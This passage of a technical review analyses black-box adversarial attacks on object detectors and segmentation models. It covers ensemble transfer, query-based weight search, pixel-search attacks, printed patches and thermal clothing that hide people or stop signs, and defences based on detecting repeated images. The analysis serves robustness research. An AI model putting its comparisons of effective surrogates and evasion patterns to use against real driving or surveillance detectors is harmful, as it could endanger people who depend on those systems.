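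They also designed an attack for DETR that uses the losses of its intermediate transformer layers. It transferred to the other DETR versions at rates of 87% to nearly 100%, but to Faster R-CNN at only 43.5%, less than plain PGD. An attacker who does not know the victim model's architecture family therefore has reason to avoid attacks tailored to one family.

### New backbones on segmentation models

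In their segmentation experiments on VOC, Cai, Tan and Asif attacked victim models with ResNet-101 backbones twice, first using surrogates with ResNet-50 backbones and then using the same surrogate designs with ResNet-101. The table shows the victims' mIoU in percent after untargeted attacks. Both victims score about 78.5% on clean images.

| Surrogates | Queries | PSPNet-Res101, ResNet-50 surrogates | PSPNet-Res101, ResNet-101 surrogates | DeepLabV3-Res101, ResNet-50 surrogates | DeepLabV3-Res101, ResNet-101 surrogates |
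|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 38.5 | 24.8 | 38.7 | 26.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 35.5 | 21.5 | 35.3 | 21.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 24.3 | 12.5 | 24.6 | 12.4 |
| 2 | 20 | 27.5 | 8.8 | 28.5 | 8.8 |
| 6 | 20 | 18.1 | 4.0 | 17.6 | 3.3 |

With 20 queries, an attack using six surrogates reduced PSPNet-Res101's mIoU to 18% when the surrogates had a different backbone from the victim, and to 4% when they had the same one. Without queries, one surrogate with the same backbone was as effective as six with a different one. With 20 queries, two surrogates with the same backbone were twice as effective as six with a different one.

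ResNet-101 uses the same kind of block as ResNet-50, repeated more times, so this is a mild test of an unfamiliar backbone. Cai, Tan and Asif did not run the opposite test, with ResNet-101 surrogates against ResNet-50 victims, so some of the improvement could be due to ResNet-101 models being better surrogates in general. They also did not mix the two backbones in one ensemble, which an attacker who did not know the victim's backbone would sensibly try. A mixed ensemble would also give weight search something useful to adjust.

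A harder test used targeted attacks on Cityscapes, with two backbones less similar to those of the surrogates. MobileNetV2 is a small network for phones, and ResNeSt is a variant of ResNet that splits its feature maps into groups and weights them by attention. Cai, Tan and Asif combined each backbone with two designs, PSPNet and FCN. PSPNet was not among the surrogates, but FCN with ResNet-50 was, so the FCN victims combine a head from the ensemble with a new backbone.

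These results and the main targeted results together form a grid of heads and backbones. Each cell shows the PSR in percent for five ResNet-50 surrogates, first without queries and then with 20.

| Victim's head | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNeSt-101 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, not among the surrogates | 52.2, then 92.9 | 23.9, then 69.1 | 8.3, then 60.4 | 7.8, then 30.2 |
| FCN, among the surrogates | 86.6 with queries (the surrogate itself) | not reported | 3.1, then 34.6 | 38.9, then 53.1 |

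With 20 queries, the attack relabelled 93% of the pixels on a ResNet-50 model with a PSPNet head, which was not in the ensemble. This was slightly more than on the surrogate FCN. Changing the backbone lowered the share of relabelled pixels by 24 to 63 points.

Queries recovered much of the PSR lost on ResNeSt. Without queries, the PSR on PSPNet with ResNeSt was 16% of the PSR on PSPNet with ResNet-50, and after 20 queries it was 65%. With MobileNetV2, this ratio rose only from 15% to 33%, and the gap grew from 44 to 63 percentage points because the attack on ResNet-50 improved faster. Queries therefore give an attacker a usable result on an unfamiliar backbone, but one far below the 93% PSR expected on ResNet-50.

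The attack did not reliably do better on models that shared a head with the ensemble. Without queries, a shared head helped on MobileNetV2, where the PSR was 39% on FCN and 8% on PSPNet. It did not help on ResNeSt, and after 20 queries the attack did much better on PSPNet than on FCN.

Heads seem to matter more for detectors than for segmentation models, as the results of Nazeri and colleagues and the resistance of DETR suggest, perhaps because detector heads and losses differ much more. But the detector victims probably all belong in the first column of the grid, where the backbone is familiar. The 68% success rate is therefore the counterpart of the 93% on PSPNet-Res50, and the 2023 detector experiments have no counterpart to the 30% on MobileNetV2. The rate on a detector with an unfamiliar backbone is probably well below 68%, but the segmentation figures are too different in kind to show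 how far below.

### A stricter test

A better protocol would leave out one whole family at a time. For detectors, the four families could be two-stage, one-stage with anchor boxes, anchor-free, and transformer-based. In each round, the surrogates come from three families and the victims from the fourth. The ensemble size and the query limit have to stay the same in every round, or a family will look hard to attack only because its round had fewer surrogates or queries.

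Within each round, heads and backbones should vary separately. The simplest design has four cells, pairing a familiar or new head with a familiar or new backbone. MMDetection already provides much of what this needs, with RetinaNet and FreeAnchor available on ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101. When both the head and the backbone are familiar, the target and a surrogate from the same library can also share initial weights. MMDetection's "Caffe-style" ResNet-50 detectors start from different ImageNet weights, so attacking one of them with PyTorch-style surrogates would separate the effect of a shared design from the effect of shared initial weights.

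The researcher should test all victims on the same objects and target labels, and can restrict the test to objects that every victim detects on the clean image. This restriction removes the uncertainty over RetinaNet and FreeAnchor. It also makes the results paired, which makes small differences between victims easier to tell from chance. However, it leaves out the objects that only the better detectors find.

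Reports on such tests should give the rate for the worst victim next to the mean. In the 2023 experiments, with two surrogates on COCO and a budget of 10, the mean was 31%, but the rate for the worst victim, DETR, was 15%. The mean is useful to an attacker who will accept any of many possible victims, but an attacker with one particular victim of unknown design needs the lower figure, as does a developer who hopes an unusual architecture will offer protection. The minimum of several noisy rates tends to be too low, so it needs an error bar or a new measurement of the worst victim on a second set of images.

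The number of PGD steps, the step size of the search and the order in which surrogates join the ensemble all affect the attack's results. If a researcher chooses these settings after testing on the victim models, those models no longer count as unseen. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the settings on one group of victims and reporting results on another.

These tests take a modest amount of computing time. At the speeds that Cai, Tan and Asif report for five detector surrogates, running five queries on each of 500 images takes at most 42 minutes per victim, or about eight hours for twelve victims, on one consumer graphics card. Segmentation takes longer, up to 15 hours per victim for 500 images with 20 queries each.

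The choice of victims matters more now than it did in 2023, because fewer new models use ResNet-50. None of the five detector victims or the segmentation victims tested by Cai, Tan and Asif has a vision-transformer backbone or one taken from a foundation model (a large model pretrained on very broad data). The nearest recent evidence comes from segmentation tests by Liu and colleagues in 2026, in which a plain attack on FCN left the transformer-based SegFormer and SETR with an mIoU roughly 30 points higher than the convolutional victims. This gap is much wider than the one between ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 on the same dataset. Pham and colleagues tested a detector with a Swin-T backbone in 2024, but used one surrogate and no fixed pixel budget.

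A newer victim model may still share a backbone with the surrogates. For example, the detrex list includes Anchor-DETR, a later descendant of DETR that uses the same ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50. An attack that transfers to it from a Faster R-CNN with that backbone has transferred only to a new detection head. To test transfer to a new backbone, the researcher would have to pick a recent YOLO model, or a DETR descendant with a vision transformer backbone, and check that no surrogate uses the same backbone.

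## How many queries are needed and what they buy

On victim models with an unfamiliar backbone, weight search recovered part of the success the transfer attack had lost, but it used 20 queries per image. The lowest counts for detectors, as few as two queries, come from the supplement to BASES, in which Cai, Song and colleagues pursued the easier goal of making detectors miss stop signs.

### Hiding stop signs

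The experiment used 100 images with stop signs from COCO's 2014 validation set, and an attack counted as successful if the victim no longer detected the sign. The perturbation budget was 16, and the limit was 50 queries. The surrogates were Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3, FreeAnchor, DETR and CenterNet, added in that order. The search started from equal weights.

The attacker used the victim's confidence in the stop sign as feedback. An ordinary detection service returns this score until the attack succeeds, so assuming access to it is more realistic than assuming access to the victim's training loss.

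The table shows the success rates, with the average number of queries in brackets.

| Ensemble size | RetinaNet | RepPoints | Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% (8.5) | 86% (8.0) | 74% (8.5) |
| 3 | 100% (3.9) | 99% (2.8) | 95% (5.4) |
| 4 | 100% (2.2) | 98% (2.2) | 97% (2.1) |
| 5 | 100% (2.0) | 99% (2.1) | 99% (2.1) |

With two surrogates, the first image hid the sign from RetinaNet in 27% of cases, and further queries raised this to 81%. With five surrogates, the attack almost never failed and took about two queries.

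The published averages seem to leave out failed attacks. The two-surrogate ensemble failed on 19 of 100 images against RetinaNet, and at 50 queries each, those failures alone used 950 queries. An average of 8.5 over all 100 images would allow only 850. With failures included, the two-surrogate ensemble used about 16 queries per image, and the five-surrogate ensemble used two. Adding three surrogates therefore reduced the number of queries by a factor of eight, twice the factor calculated from the published averages.

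Some of the victims were similar to surrogates in the ensemble. FreeAnchor, the third surrogate, has the same head as RetinaNet, and DETR, the fourth, belongs to the same family as Deformable DETR. But FreeAnchor also raised the success rate on the other two victims by 13 and 21 points, so similarity can't fully explain the gains.

The experiment covers only one object class, with a standard shape and colour, and hiding an object is an easy goal. The detectors had probably seen many of the test images, because they were trained on COCO's 2017 training set, which includes most of the 2014 validation images. On the harder task of relabelling a random object, Cai, Tan and Asif reached a 68% success rate with five surrogates and five queries, at a smaller perturbation budget of 10.

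### Most of the gain comes early

Cai, Tan and Asif also plotted success against the number of queries, up to 10 for detectors and 20 for segmentation models. Success on detectors rose most in the first two steps, and mIoU on segmentation models fell most in the first three or four. After that, both curves flattened.

In their ablation, later queries helped less than the first. With two balanced surrogates on VOC at budget 10, the attack succeeded on 28% of images with one query and 49% with five. The four later queries thus succeeded on 29% of the images where the first had failed, or about 8% per query. If each query had independently succeeded as often as the first, five would have reached 81%.

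Later queries succeed less often for at least two reasons. The remaining images are harder to attack, and each new attempt mixes the same gradients slightly differently, so it tends to fail where the previous one failed. An attacker who has used five queries on a detector would probably gain more from another surrogate than from five more queries. Adding FCOS to this pair raised the average success rate by 9 points with the same query limit.

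### Changing the rest of the scene

A detector's output for one object depends partly on what surrounds it. Cai, Xie and colleagues used this in their context-aware attack, which relabels other objects so that the wrong label fits the scene. From a large set of photographs, they counted how often each pair of categories appears together, and recorded how far apart the objects usually are and how large. An attack then runs as follows:

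1. The attacker tries to relabel only the victim object, for instance a bird as a table.
2. If that fails, the attacker also relabels another object, called a helper, with a label that often accompanies the target. A second bird might become a chair.
3. If the attack still fails, the attacker adds further helpers, one per attempt. When the scene has no objects left to relabel, the attacker tries to make the detector see an extra chair, in a typical place and of a typical size.
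4. The attacker stops at the first success or after five helpers.

This takes up to six queries, and the attacker uses the answers only to decide when to stop.

To check whether the context mattered, the researchers ran a version with random helpers. The table gives this version's mean success rate (in percent) over the five victims that the 2023 paper also used, alongside that paper's results for balanced weights.

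| Attack | VOC, budget 10 | VOC, budget 20 | VOC, budget 30 | COCO, budget 10 | COCO, budget 20 | COCO, budget 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim object only | 16.4 | 27.2 | 33.7 | 8.8 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Random helpers | 24.7 | 37.8 | 44.4 | 12.0 | 25.6 | 29.3 |
| Context-aware helpers | 27.2 | 43.2 | 49.4 | 15.5 | 27.8 | 32.2 |
| Balanced weights, one image | 27.9 | 43.0 | 48.0 | 16.0 | 26.5 | 31.4 |
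| Balanced weights with search | 48.7 | 67.3 | 76.1 | 30.6 | 49.7 | 57.6 |

On VOC at budget 10, random helpers gave 77% of the gain from context-aware helpers, or 79% if Deformable DETR, a sixth victim in the original study, is included. Across the six settings, the share ranged from 48% to 80%. Most of the benefit therefore did not come from matching labels to the scene. The attacker got several different images to try, and any change to the surroundings may also have weakened the victim's evidence for the original label. The study did not test repeated attempts without helpers, which would separate these two effects.

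A single image made with balanced weights came within 1.5 points of the whole series of context-aware attempts in every setting. Both attacks used the same two surrogates, but the context-aware attack used the fixed four-to-one weights that left YOLOv3 dominant. Balancing the weights takes no queries and helped about as much as five retries. The two papers may have used different numbers of PGD steps, so the match could be partly luck. Context-aware helpers might still improve an attack that uses balanced weights, but neither paper tests that combination.

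### One well-chosen image

Cai, Rane and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors*, planned the attack before the first attempt. They assumed that the attacker gets no answers from the victim model, and that the model flags a possible attack if it detects two categories that never appeared together in the training data. A person relabelled as a boat next to a stop sign would fail this check.

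The attacker sends one image that relabels every object in the scene at once, using only labels that occur together with the target. If several labels qualify, the attacker picks the one that is easiest to achieve. The researchers measured this beforehand by attacking a surrogate and recording how often each category turned into each of the others. VOC has 380 such pairs and COCO has 6,320, and the attacker has to repeat the measurements for each surrogate and budget.

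They compared this with the one-helper-at-a-time method under the same check. The table shows the mean success rate in percent on RetinaNet, Libra R-CNN and FoveaBox, using VOC images and Faster R-CNN as the only surrogate. The last six columns give the cumulative rate after one to six attempts.

| Budget | One planned image | 1 attempt | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26.3 | 16.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 | 35.1 | 38.4 | 40.7 |
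| 20 | 49.6 | 31.9 | 39.9 | 47.9 | 54.1 | 57.9 | 61.7 |
| 30 | 53.5 | 35.7 | 44.9 | 51.9 | 59.3 | 64.5 | 67.6 |

The planned image did as well as slightly more than two attempts at budget 10 and slightly more than three at budgets 20 and 30. As with balancing, the attacker replaced queries with computation on a surrogate.

An attacker can also gain from retries alone. In the table, the success rate at budget 10 rose by 22 points between the first attempt and the fifth, although the attacker learned only whether each attempt had worked. Weight search with two balanced surrogates also gained 22 points over five queries on the same three victims at the same budget. The two figures are not quite comparable, because part of the gain from helpers comes from passing the consistency check, which an attack on a single object often fails. Still, a gain of this size does not by itself show that the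 victim's scores helped.

### Searching over pixels

An attacker can also search over the pixel values directly, but this takes many more queries. In *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2022) presented what they believed was the first query-based black-box attack on object detectors. Their attack, PRFA, uses only the victim's final boxes and their scores. It perturbs random rectangles in the parts of the image likely to contain objects, then queries the victim to check whether the detections got worse.

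Non-maximum suppression makes detectors difficult to attack with this kind of search, because when the attack removes one box, a duplicate that the detector would otherwise have deleted can take its place. PRFA counters this by flipping the sign of the perturbation across a rectangle, so that different parts of an object no longer look alike. To save queries, it starts by perturbing several rectangles at once and gradually reduces the number to one.

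*A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaces the random search with a genetic algorithm, GARSDC. It keeps a set of candidate perturbations, scores them using the victim model's output, and combines and mutates the better ones. The score rewards false boxes as well as missing ones, because false boxes can displace the replacement boxes that hinder other attacks.

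GARSDC is also a hybrid attack, because it takes its first candidates from transfer attacks on two detectors, one with a VGG16 backbone and one with a ResNet backbone. Liang, Li and colleagues chose this starting point after examining more than 40 detectors and finding that perturbations transferred well between those with the same backbone. Over 80% of the detectors used a ResNet or one of its derivatives, so a ResNet is the obvious first guess for an attacker who doesn't know the target's backbone.

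Cai, Tan and Asif set both attacks beside their own vanishing attack on the detector ATSS:

| Attack | Use of surrogates | Queries | mAP of ATSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | – | – | 0.54 |
| PRFA | none for gradients | 3,500 | 0.20 |
| GARSDC | starting perturbations only | 1,837 | 0.04 |
| Ensemble with weight search | five, for every query | 10 | 0.00 |

By these figures, the ensemble used about 180 times fewer queries than GARSDC and 350 times fewer than PRFA, and did more damage. The comparison omits the perturbation budgets of all three attacks. The perturbations from GARSDC and PRFA are described as clearly visible, so a common small budget would probably favour the ensemble even more. But the ensemble may have had better feedback, since the 2023 method compares values of the victim's loss.

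In the table, the pixel search GARSDC uses just over half as many queries as PRFA, the other pixel search. The claim in the GARSDC abstract that it cuts queries "by about 1000 times" compared with PRFA must therefore mean about 1,000 fewer queries.

BASES offers a better-controlled comparison in its classifier experiments, where a pixel search and weight search started from the same images. With 20 equally weighted surrogates, the first image made DenseNet-121 predict the chosen wrong label in 75.5% of cases. The researchers then ran Square Attack, a strong pixel search, on the failures, with up to 500 queries for each. It succeeded on 34% of them, averaging 238 queries per success. Weight search, with a limit of 50 queries, succeeded on about 98% of the same failures.

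The published averages, which again leave out the failures, are 24.5 queries for the version with Square Attack and 1.8 for weight search. Counting each failure at its query limit gives about 100 queries per image for Square Attack and two for weight search.

An attack with good surrogates can still need many queries if it uses few of them at a time. GFCS, another hybrid attack on classifiers, had the same 20 surrogates as weight search but used the gradient of only one per query. On VGG-19 it took 101 queries on average and succeeded in 89% of cases, while weight search took 3.0 and succeeded in 96%. TREMBA, which searches over the inputs of a trained perturbation generator, took 92 queries and also succeeded in 89% of cases. However, its generator was trained on only four surrogates. When weight search also had four, it beat TREMBA at low query counts but lost to it at higher ones.

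### Feedback or extra tries

The gains from weight search may come from using the victim model's outputs to guide the search, or simply from trying several different images. Much of the evidence on this comes from classifiers.

Cai, Song and colleagues ran weight search against VGG-19, let it continue after it succeeded, and saved every image. They then sent the saved images one after another to six other classifiers that returned only a label. The attack reached a targeted success rate of almost 100% on five of them. On the sixth, the large vision transformer ViT-L-16, the rate rose from 18% with the first image to 63% over the whole series.

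VGG-19's scores guided the search for these images, and none of the six victims influenced it. An attacker can run a model like VGG-19 on their own computer, so withholding the victims' scores would have done little to protect the convolutional classifiers. The attack worked less well on the transformer, and the researchers do not report whether a search guided by its own scores would have beaten 63%.

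Two of their side experiments also raise doubts about how much the choice of weights matters. One replaced the comparison of two queries with the exact gradient of the victim's loss, which only someone with full access to the victim model could compute. The success rates were about the same, so either comparing two queries already gives nearly the best weights, or the attack works without particularly good ones.

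In the other, they varied the step size of the weight search from 0.001 to 0.02, and the results hardly changed. With 20 surrogates the average weight is 0.05, so the smallest step changes an average weight by 2%. Fifty queries allow about 24 such changes, or one or two per surrogate, which would leave the weights almost the same as at the start. Yet on VGG-19, weight search raised the success rate from 54% on the first query to 96% after 50.

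In the published pseudocode, the procedure that crafts an image takes a starting perturbation as input, and the search keeps the perturbation from the better of each pair of queries. This and the detector results suggest that PGD continues from the last image kept, so the improvement may come largely from a longer attack on the surrogates. Liu, Guo and Gao found no benefit from longer runs on a single classifier, but 20 surrogates leave less room for overfitting than one. Small changes in the weights may also matter more than they seem to, because they flip the sign of the combined gradient wherever the surrogates' gradients nearly cancel out.

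The segmentation results fit the same explanation. With six surrogates, one pass through the weights takes 13 queries, but mIoU fell most in the first three or four steps. If a step is one query, most of the weights had not yet changed by then.

There is also evidence that the choice of weights matters. Cai, Song and colleagues mapped a victim's loss for every mixture of three surrogates on several individual images. The attack succeeds in some regions of these maps and fails in others, so some weights are clearly better than others in a small ensemble. The large effect of balancing on detectors is further evidence. It remains uncertain whether the victim's answers lead to better weights than the attacker could have set without them.

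Neither BASES nor the 2023 paper compares weight search with random weights at the same number of queries. A full test on detectors would compare four attacks at five queries each:

- weight search guided by the victim's answers
- random weights close to the balanced ones
- balanced weights throughout, with PGD continuing between queries
- saved images from a weight search against a detector that the attacker holds

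If the last three came close to the first, a detection service would gain little by hiding its scores.

*SegTrans* and Liu et al. later reran the 2023 attack on segmentation models, but their results give little information about how much each query adds.

### Whether a service would notice

All the images in one attack are versions of the same photograph. If the attack can change each pixel value by at most 10 levels out of 255, any two of these images differ by at most 20 levels at any pixel value. A service could keep small copies of recent uploads and compare new images with them. This takes little computation, but the service has to decide how many near-identical images to tolerate.

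An alarm triggered by 100 similar images would stop PRFA less than 3% of the way through its 3,500 queries, but would never catch an ensemble attack limited to 10 queries. An alarm triggered by the second similar image would catch most few-query attacks, especially if the attacker had first sent the clean photograph, but it would also go off for customers who upload video frames or send the same picture twice. An attacker could avoid either alarm by spreading the queries over several accounts, unless the service compared uploads across accounts.

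Cai, Rane and colleagues give the risk of exposure as a reason to avoid queries altogether. Cai, Song and colleagues kept their query limits low because ordinary users cannot run many queries. Neither group tested a defence that looks for repeated images, so it is an assumption that five or ten queries would go unnoticed.

The zero-query experiments allow a rough estimate of how well such a defence could work. Suppose a service blocked an account at its third near-identical image, not counting the clean one. At budget 10, the attacker who adds one helper at a time would get two attempts instead of six, and would succeed on 24% of images instead of 41%. The attacker who sends one planned image would still succeed on 26%, because the service would have nothing to compare it with.

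Checking the labels for consistency works as a defence even on a single image. With Faster R-CNN as the surrogate and a budget of 10, an attack on one object succeeded on 31% of images in the 2023 paper, where the three victim models made no such check. In the zero-query study, the same three models did check, and the first attempt succeeded on 16%. The two studies differ in other details, but the check seems to have stopped about half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Relabelling the whole scene consistently recovered most of that loss, but it required a surrogate study for every pair of categories.

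## Printed patches and commercial services

An attacker trying to fool a street camera usually cannot edit the image that reaches the detector, but can change the scene with a printed patch or a patterned garment. Such a pattern is visible, its pixel values can change by any amount, and it has to work in every scene where it appears. Its success rate is therefore not comparable to that of a faint perturbation computed for a single photograph.

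### One pattern for many scenes

Training a patch on several detectors uses the same weighted sum of losses as before, averaged over many scenes:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\min_{p} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i \, \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\left[\mathcal{L}_i\left(f_i\left(A(x, p, \tau)\right)\right)\right]$$

- $p$ is the patch, and $\hat{p}$ is the best one found.
- $A(x, p, \tau)$ is the photograph $x$ with the patch pasted into it.
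- $\tau$ is a random change in size, angle or lighting, which imitates what a camera would see.
- $\mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}$ is the average over photographs and random changes.
- $\alpha_i$, $f_i$ and $\mathcal{L}_i$ are the weight, the surrogate and its loss, as before.

The size of the patch and the range of conditions in which it must work limit the attacker. A visible patch can also hide an object by covering part of it, so experiments need a control patch of the same size with a plain or random pattern.

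Patterns of this kind predate weight search. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2020), Wu, Lim and colleagues used wearable patterns against YOLOv2, and the BASES paper by Cai and colleagues cites that work as an early example of summing models' losses. T-SEA, the single-model attack from 2023, instead varies its one model, the training images and the patch, a procedure called self-ensemble. T-SEA is now mainly a baseline for newer patches.

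### A patch for driving scenes

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents AdvAD, a patch trained on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. SSD is the only victim not used in training. The table shows each detector's mAP on COCO images with a patch in place, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. An asterisk marks a detector the attacker did not use as a surrogate. AdvPatch is an older method.

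| Patch | Surrogates | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain white | none | 53.8* | 45.6* | 52.1* |
| AdvPatch | YOLOv5 | 25.2 | 33.6* | 37.5* |
| T-SEA | YOLOv5 | 28.2 | 34.4* | 40.1* |
| AdvAD | YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN | 23.6 | 29.3 | 32.1* |
| AdvAD | YOLOv5, SSD | 33.1 | 33.9* | 21.0 |
| AdvAD | Faster R-CNN, SSD | 28.2* | 28.3 | 29.0 |
| AdvAD | all three | 22.9 | 29.4 | 30.7 |

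On SSD, the two-surrogate AdvAD patch lowered mAP 5.4 points more than AdvPatch, the best single-surrogate patch. On VOC images, the difference was 2.5 points. These are the closest available figures for the gain over one surrogate, but they don't isolate it, because AdvPatch and AdvAD also differ in their losses and training. The comparison does not include an AdvAD patch trained on YOLOv5 alone.

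Among the three pairs, the patch trained on Faster R-CNN and SSD hurt YOLOv5 more than the patch trained on YOLOv5 and SSD did, even though YOLOv5 was not one of its surrogates. SSD was a surrogate each time, but its mAP was 21 when its partner was YOLOv5 and 29 to 31 whenever Faster R-CNN was in the ensemble. Training against Faster R-CNN may have fitted the patch to that model's weaknesses and made it less effective against SSD. Chance may also play a part, because each row comes from a single patch, and testing that patch on thousands of images does not show how much the results would differ with a second training run.

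The physical evidence consists of photographs of printed patches, taken indoors and outdoors, in which detectors miss people and vehicles. The researchers give no success rate for these trials, so it is unknown how much less effective this patch is in physical tests than in digital ones. The same comparison is also unknown for their tests in CARLA, a driving simulator.

### Adaptive weights without queries

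AdvAD starts with equal weights and adjusts them during training. At each step it subtracts from every weight a small multiple of the gradient of the total loss with respect to that weight, then normalizes the weights. Since the total is a weighted sum, that gradient is the surrogate's own loss, and the rule amounts to

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i - \eta \, \mathcal{L}_i$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose two surrogates have losses of 0.6 and 0.2 and the step size is 0.1. Weights of 0.5 each become 0.44 and 0.48, or 0.478 and 0.522 after division by their sum. The detector with the larger loss, which the patch fools less well, loses influence.

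AdvAD's rule shifts the weights in the same direction as the balancing formula, but it has no natural stopping point. For these losses, balancing would set the weights at 0.25 and 0.75, so that each surrogate contributes 0.15. If the losses stayed the same, AdvAD's rule would move the weights past those values until the harder detector had almost no influence. A min-max scheme, which the earlier method DOEPatch uses, normally gives more weight to the detector that is still harder to fool.

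The rule made almost no difference. Without it, mAP was 0.3 points higher on YOLOv5, 0.4 on Faster R-CNN and 0.1 on SSD. Differences this small could come from the randomness of training, although the paper calls adaptive weighting important. Balancing helped digital perturbations far more, probably because of the choice of loss. Cai, Tan and Asif added up the detectors' training losses, which are on very different scales. AdvAD multiplies the average object confidence by a classification loss, and each of these is about the same size from one detector to another. An attacker who builds the same kind of loss for every surrogate has little left to balance.

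Like balancing, adaptive weighting gives the same result whatever the victim is. Weight search could in principle tune a patch to one victim, but it would take much longer than in a digital attack. In the study of thermal clothing described below, computing one pattern took about six hours on a server with eight graphics cards. Trying five sets of weights would therefore take 30 hours, compared with a few seconds for a digital attack on a detector. Each set would also need a test on many photographs, since one image is weak evidence of how well a pattern works across scenes. With 100 photographs per set, five sets would require 500 queries, although the attacker would make them only once and could then reuse the patch. Neither of the two studies tried weight search.

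### Clothing against thermal detectors

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) better measures the benefit of using several surrogates. Thermal cameras record heat, so the pattern consists of squares that look dark to the camera and are hard to notice by eye. The researchers optimized only the positions and rotations of 36 squares, 108 numbers in all. They made one pattern on YOLOv9 and another on YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR together, summing the three detectors' object scores with equal weights. They then tested both patterns on nine other detectors.

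In digital tests on rendered images, the mean success rate over the nine victims was 40% for the YOLOv9 pattern and 75% for the ensemble pattern. The next table gives the success rates (in percent) for six of the victims, in digital tests and with volunteers wearing real clothing. The ensemble is labeled "Three".

| Victim | Closest surrogate | YOLOv9 only, digital | Three, digital | YOLOv9 only, physical | Three, physical |
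|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | Deformable DETR | 26.3 | 70.5 | 18.6 | 57.3 |
| YOLOv7 | YOLOv9 | 54.0 | 78.1 | 46.3 | 65.2 |
| YOLOv8 | YOLOv9 | 58.4 | 80.3 | 50.1 | 68.3 |
| YOLOv11 | YOLOv9 | 50.3 | 76.0 | 41.9 | 62.6 |
| Mask R-CNN | Faster R-CNN | 43.4 | 72.6 | 39.2 | 68.0 |
| Cascade R-CNN | Faster R-CNN | 40.1 | 70.4 | 31.1 | 59.7 |
| Mean of the six | | 45.4 | 74.6 | 37.9 | 63.5 |

On real clothing, the success rate fell by 11 points for the ensemble pattern and 7.5 points for the single-surrogate YOLOv9 pattern, about a sixth of the digital rate in each case. The ensemble pattern still succeeded 1.7 times as often as the YOLOv9 pattern, compared with 1.6 times in the digital tests. When the YOLOv9 pattern attacked YOLOv9, its success rate fell by 6 points indoors and 10 outdoors.

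The gain was largest on the victims least like YOLOv9. The digital rate rose from 29% to 75% over the four transformer-based victims (DETR, DINO, DDQ and DAB-DETR), and from 54% to 78% on the three other YOLO models. All nine victims shared a family with at least one of the three surrogates, though, and the held-out tests on digital perturbations suggest the rates would be lower on a detector from a new family.

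The study compares the ensemble with only one single surrogate, YOLOv9. Deformable DETR alone might have done much better than YOLOv9 on the four transformer-based victims, which would shrink the ensemble's lead there.

The transfer results also lack a control. On YOLOv9, squares in random positions hid the person in 38% of digital images, compared with 5% for ordinary clothing. The YOLOv9 pattern reached only 26 to 31% on the transformer-based victims. Without rates for random squares on those detectors, it is unclear whether the pattern transferred at all or the squares just covered enough of the body. The ensemble's rates are far enough above 38% that covering alone is an unlikely explanation.

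The study counts a person as hidden when the detector's score is below 0.7, so a higher threshold gives a higher success rate. Distance and posture also affect the clothing's success rate, a problem that perturbations applied to the image file don't have. Against YOLOv9, the clothing worked on more than 78% of images up to eight metres and much less often beyond that. With arms crossed, the rate fell from 81% to 61% because the arms covered the front of the pattern.

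### Which single surrogate to start from

The choice of surrogate matters most when an attacker can use only one. In the transfer matrix from *AdvSerial*, patterns made on Deformable DETR did well on YOLO models, while patterns made on YOLO models did poorly on Faster R-CNN. Taken at face value, the matrix suggests starting with a transformer-based detector, then adding a YOLO model.

A test in simulated weather supports the same conclusion. Averaged over five conditions, the pattern made on Deformable DETR succeeded in 63% of cases, against 53% for the pattern made on YOLOv5 and 44% for the one made on Faster R-CNN. Without any pattern, the detector missed 17%. The paper does not identify the attacked detector, though its example pictures show YOLOv5's confidence. If it was YOLOv5, a pattern made on a detector from another family beat the one made on YOLOv5.

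One explanation is that Deformable DETR is larger and harder to fool than most of the YOLO versions, so a pattern that fools it also fools them. It needs about ten times as much computation per image as the small YOLOv5. But YOLOv3 needs nearly twice as much as Deformable DETR, so size cannot be the full explanation if YOLOv3 was among the YOLO models whose patterns transferred badly to Faster R-CNN.

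The matrix is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own comparison to earlier patches. There, a pattern made on YOLOv2 reached 77 to 79% on Faster R-CNN, depending on how much overlap counts as a detection, but no YOLO pattern in the matrix gets above 30% on that detector. The paper does not explain the difference. The lowest value in the matrix, 3.81%, is slightly below the 5 to 6% that a plain white pattern achieved in that comparison, which would mean no transfer at all.

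Work on stop signs gives another reason for caution. *SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes patches meant to stay harmless until coloured light falls on them. In outdoor trials, patches made on a single surrogate (YOLOv3, YOLOv5 or Faster R-CNN) hid the sign from the other two detectors in 81 to 95% of cases. Patches made on the two YOLO models hid it from Faster R-CNN in 91% and 86% of cases. A stop sign always has the same shape and colours, whereas people differ in posture and clothing, so a pattern made for a sign may depend less on the particular detector than one made for a person.

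The mean rate for hiding the sign was 87% in these outdoor trials, against 60% in the simulation. That is the opposite of the thermal result, but the two settings were hardly alike, because the simulation used varied driving photographs and the outdoor trials used one sign on a campus road. Ambient light also made a large difference, with the patch hiding the sign in 20% of cases by day, 97% at twilight and 73% at night. At night, however, the detector recognized the sign in only 7% of cases before any coloured light fell on it, so most of the night-time figure has little to do with the attack.

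The best surrogate may depend as much on the attack's goal as on the object. In the digital relabelling tests by Cai, Tan and Asif, Deformable DETR was a worse surrogate than YOLOv3 against the four convolutional victims. The ranking in the AdvSerial matrix therefore seems safe to use only for hiding pedestrians with large visible patterns, and even that use rests on one paper with conflicting figures. A mixed ensemble like the one in the thermal study is the safer choice.

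### A test on Google Cloud Vision

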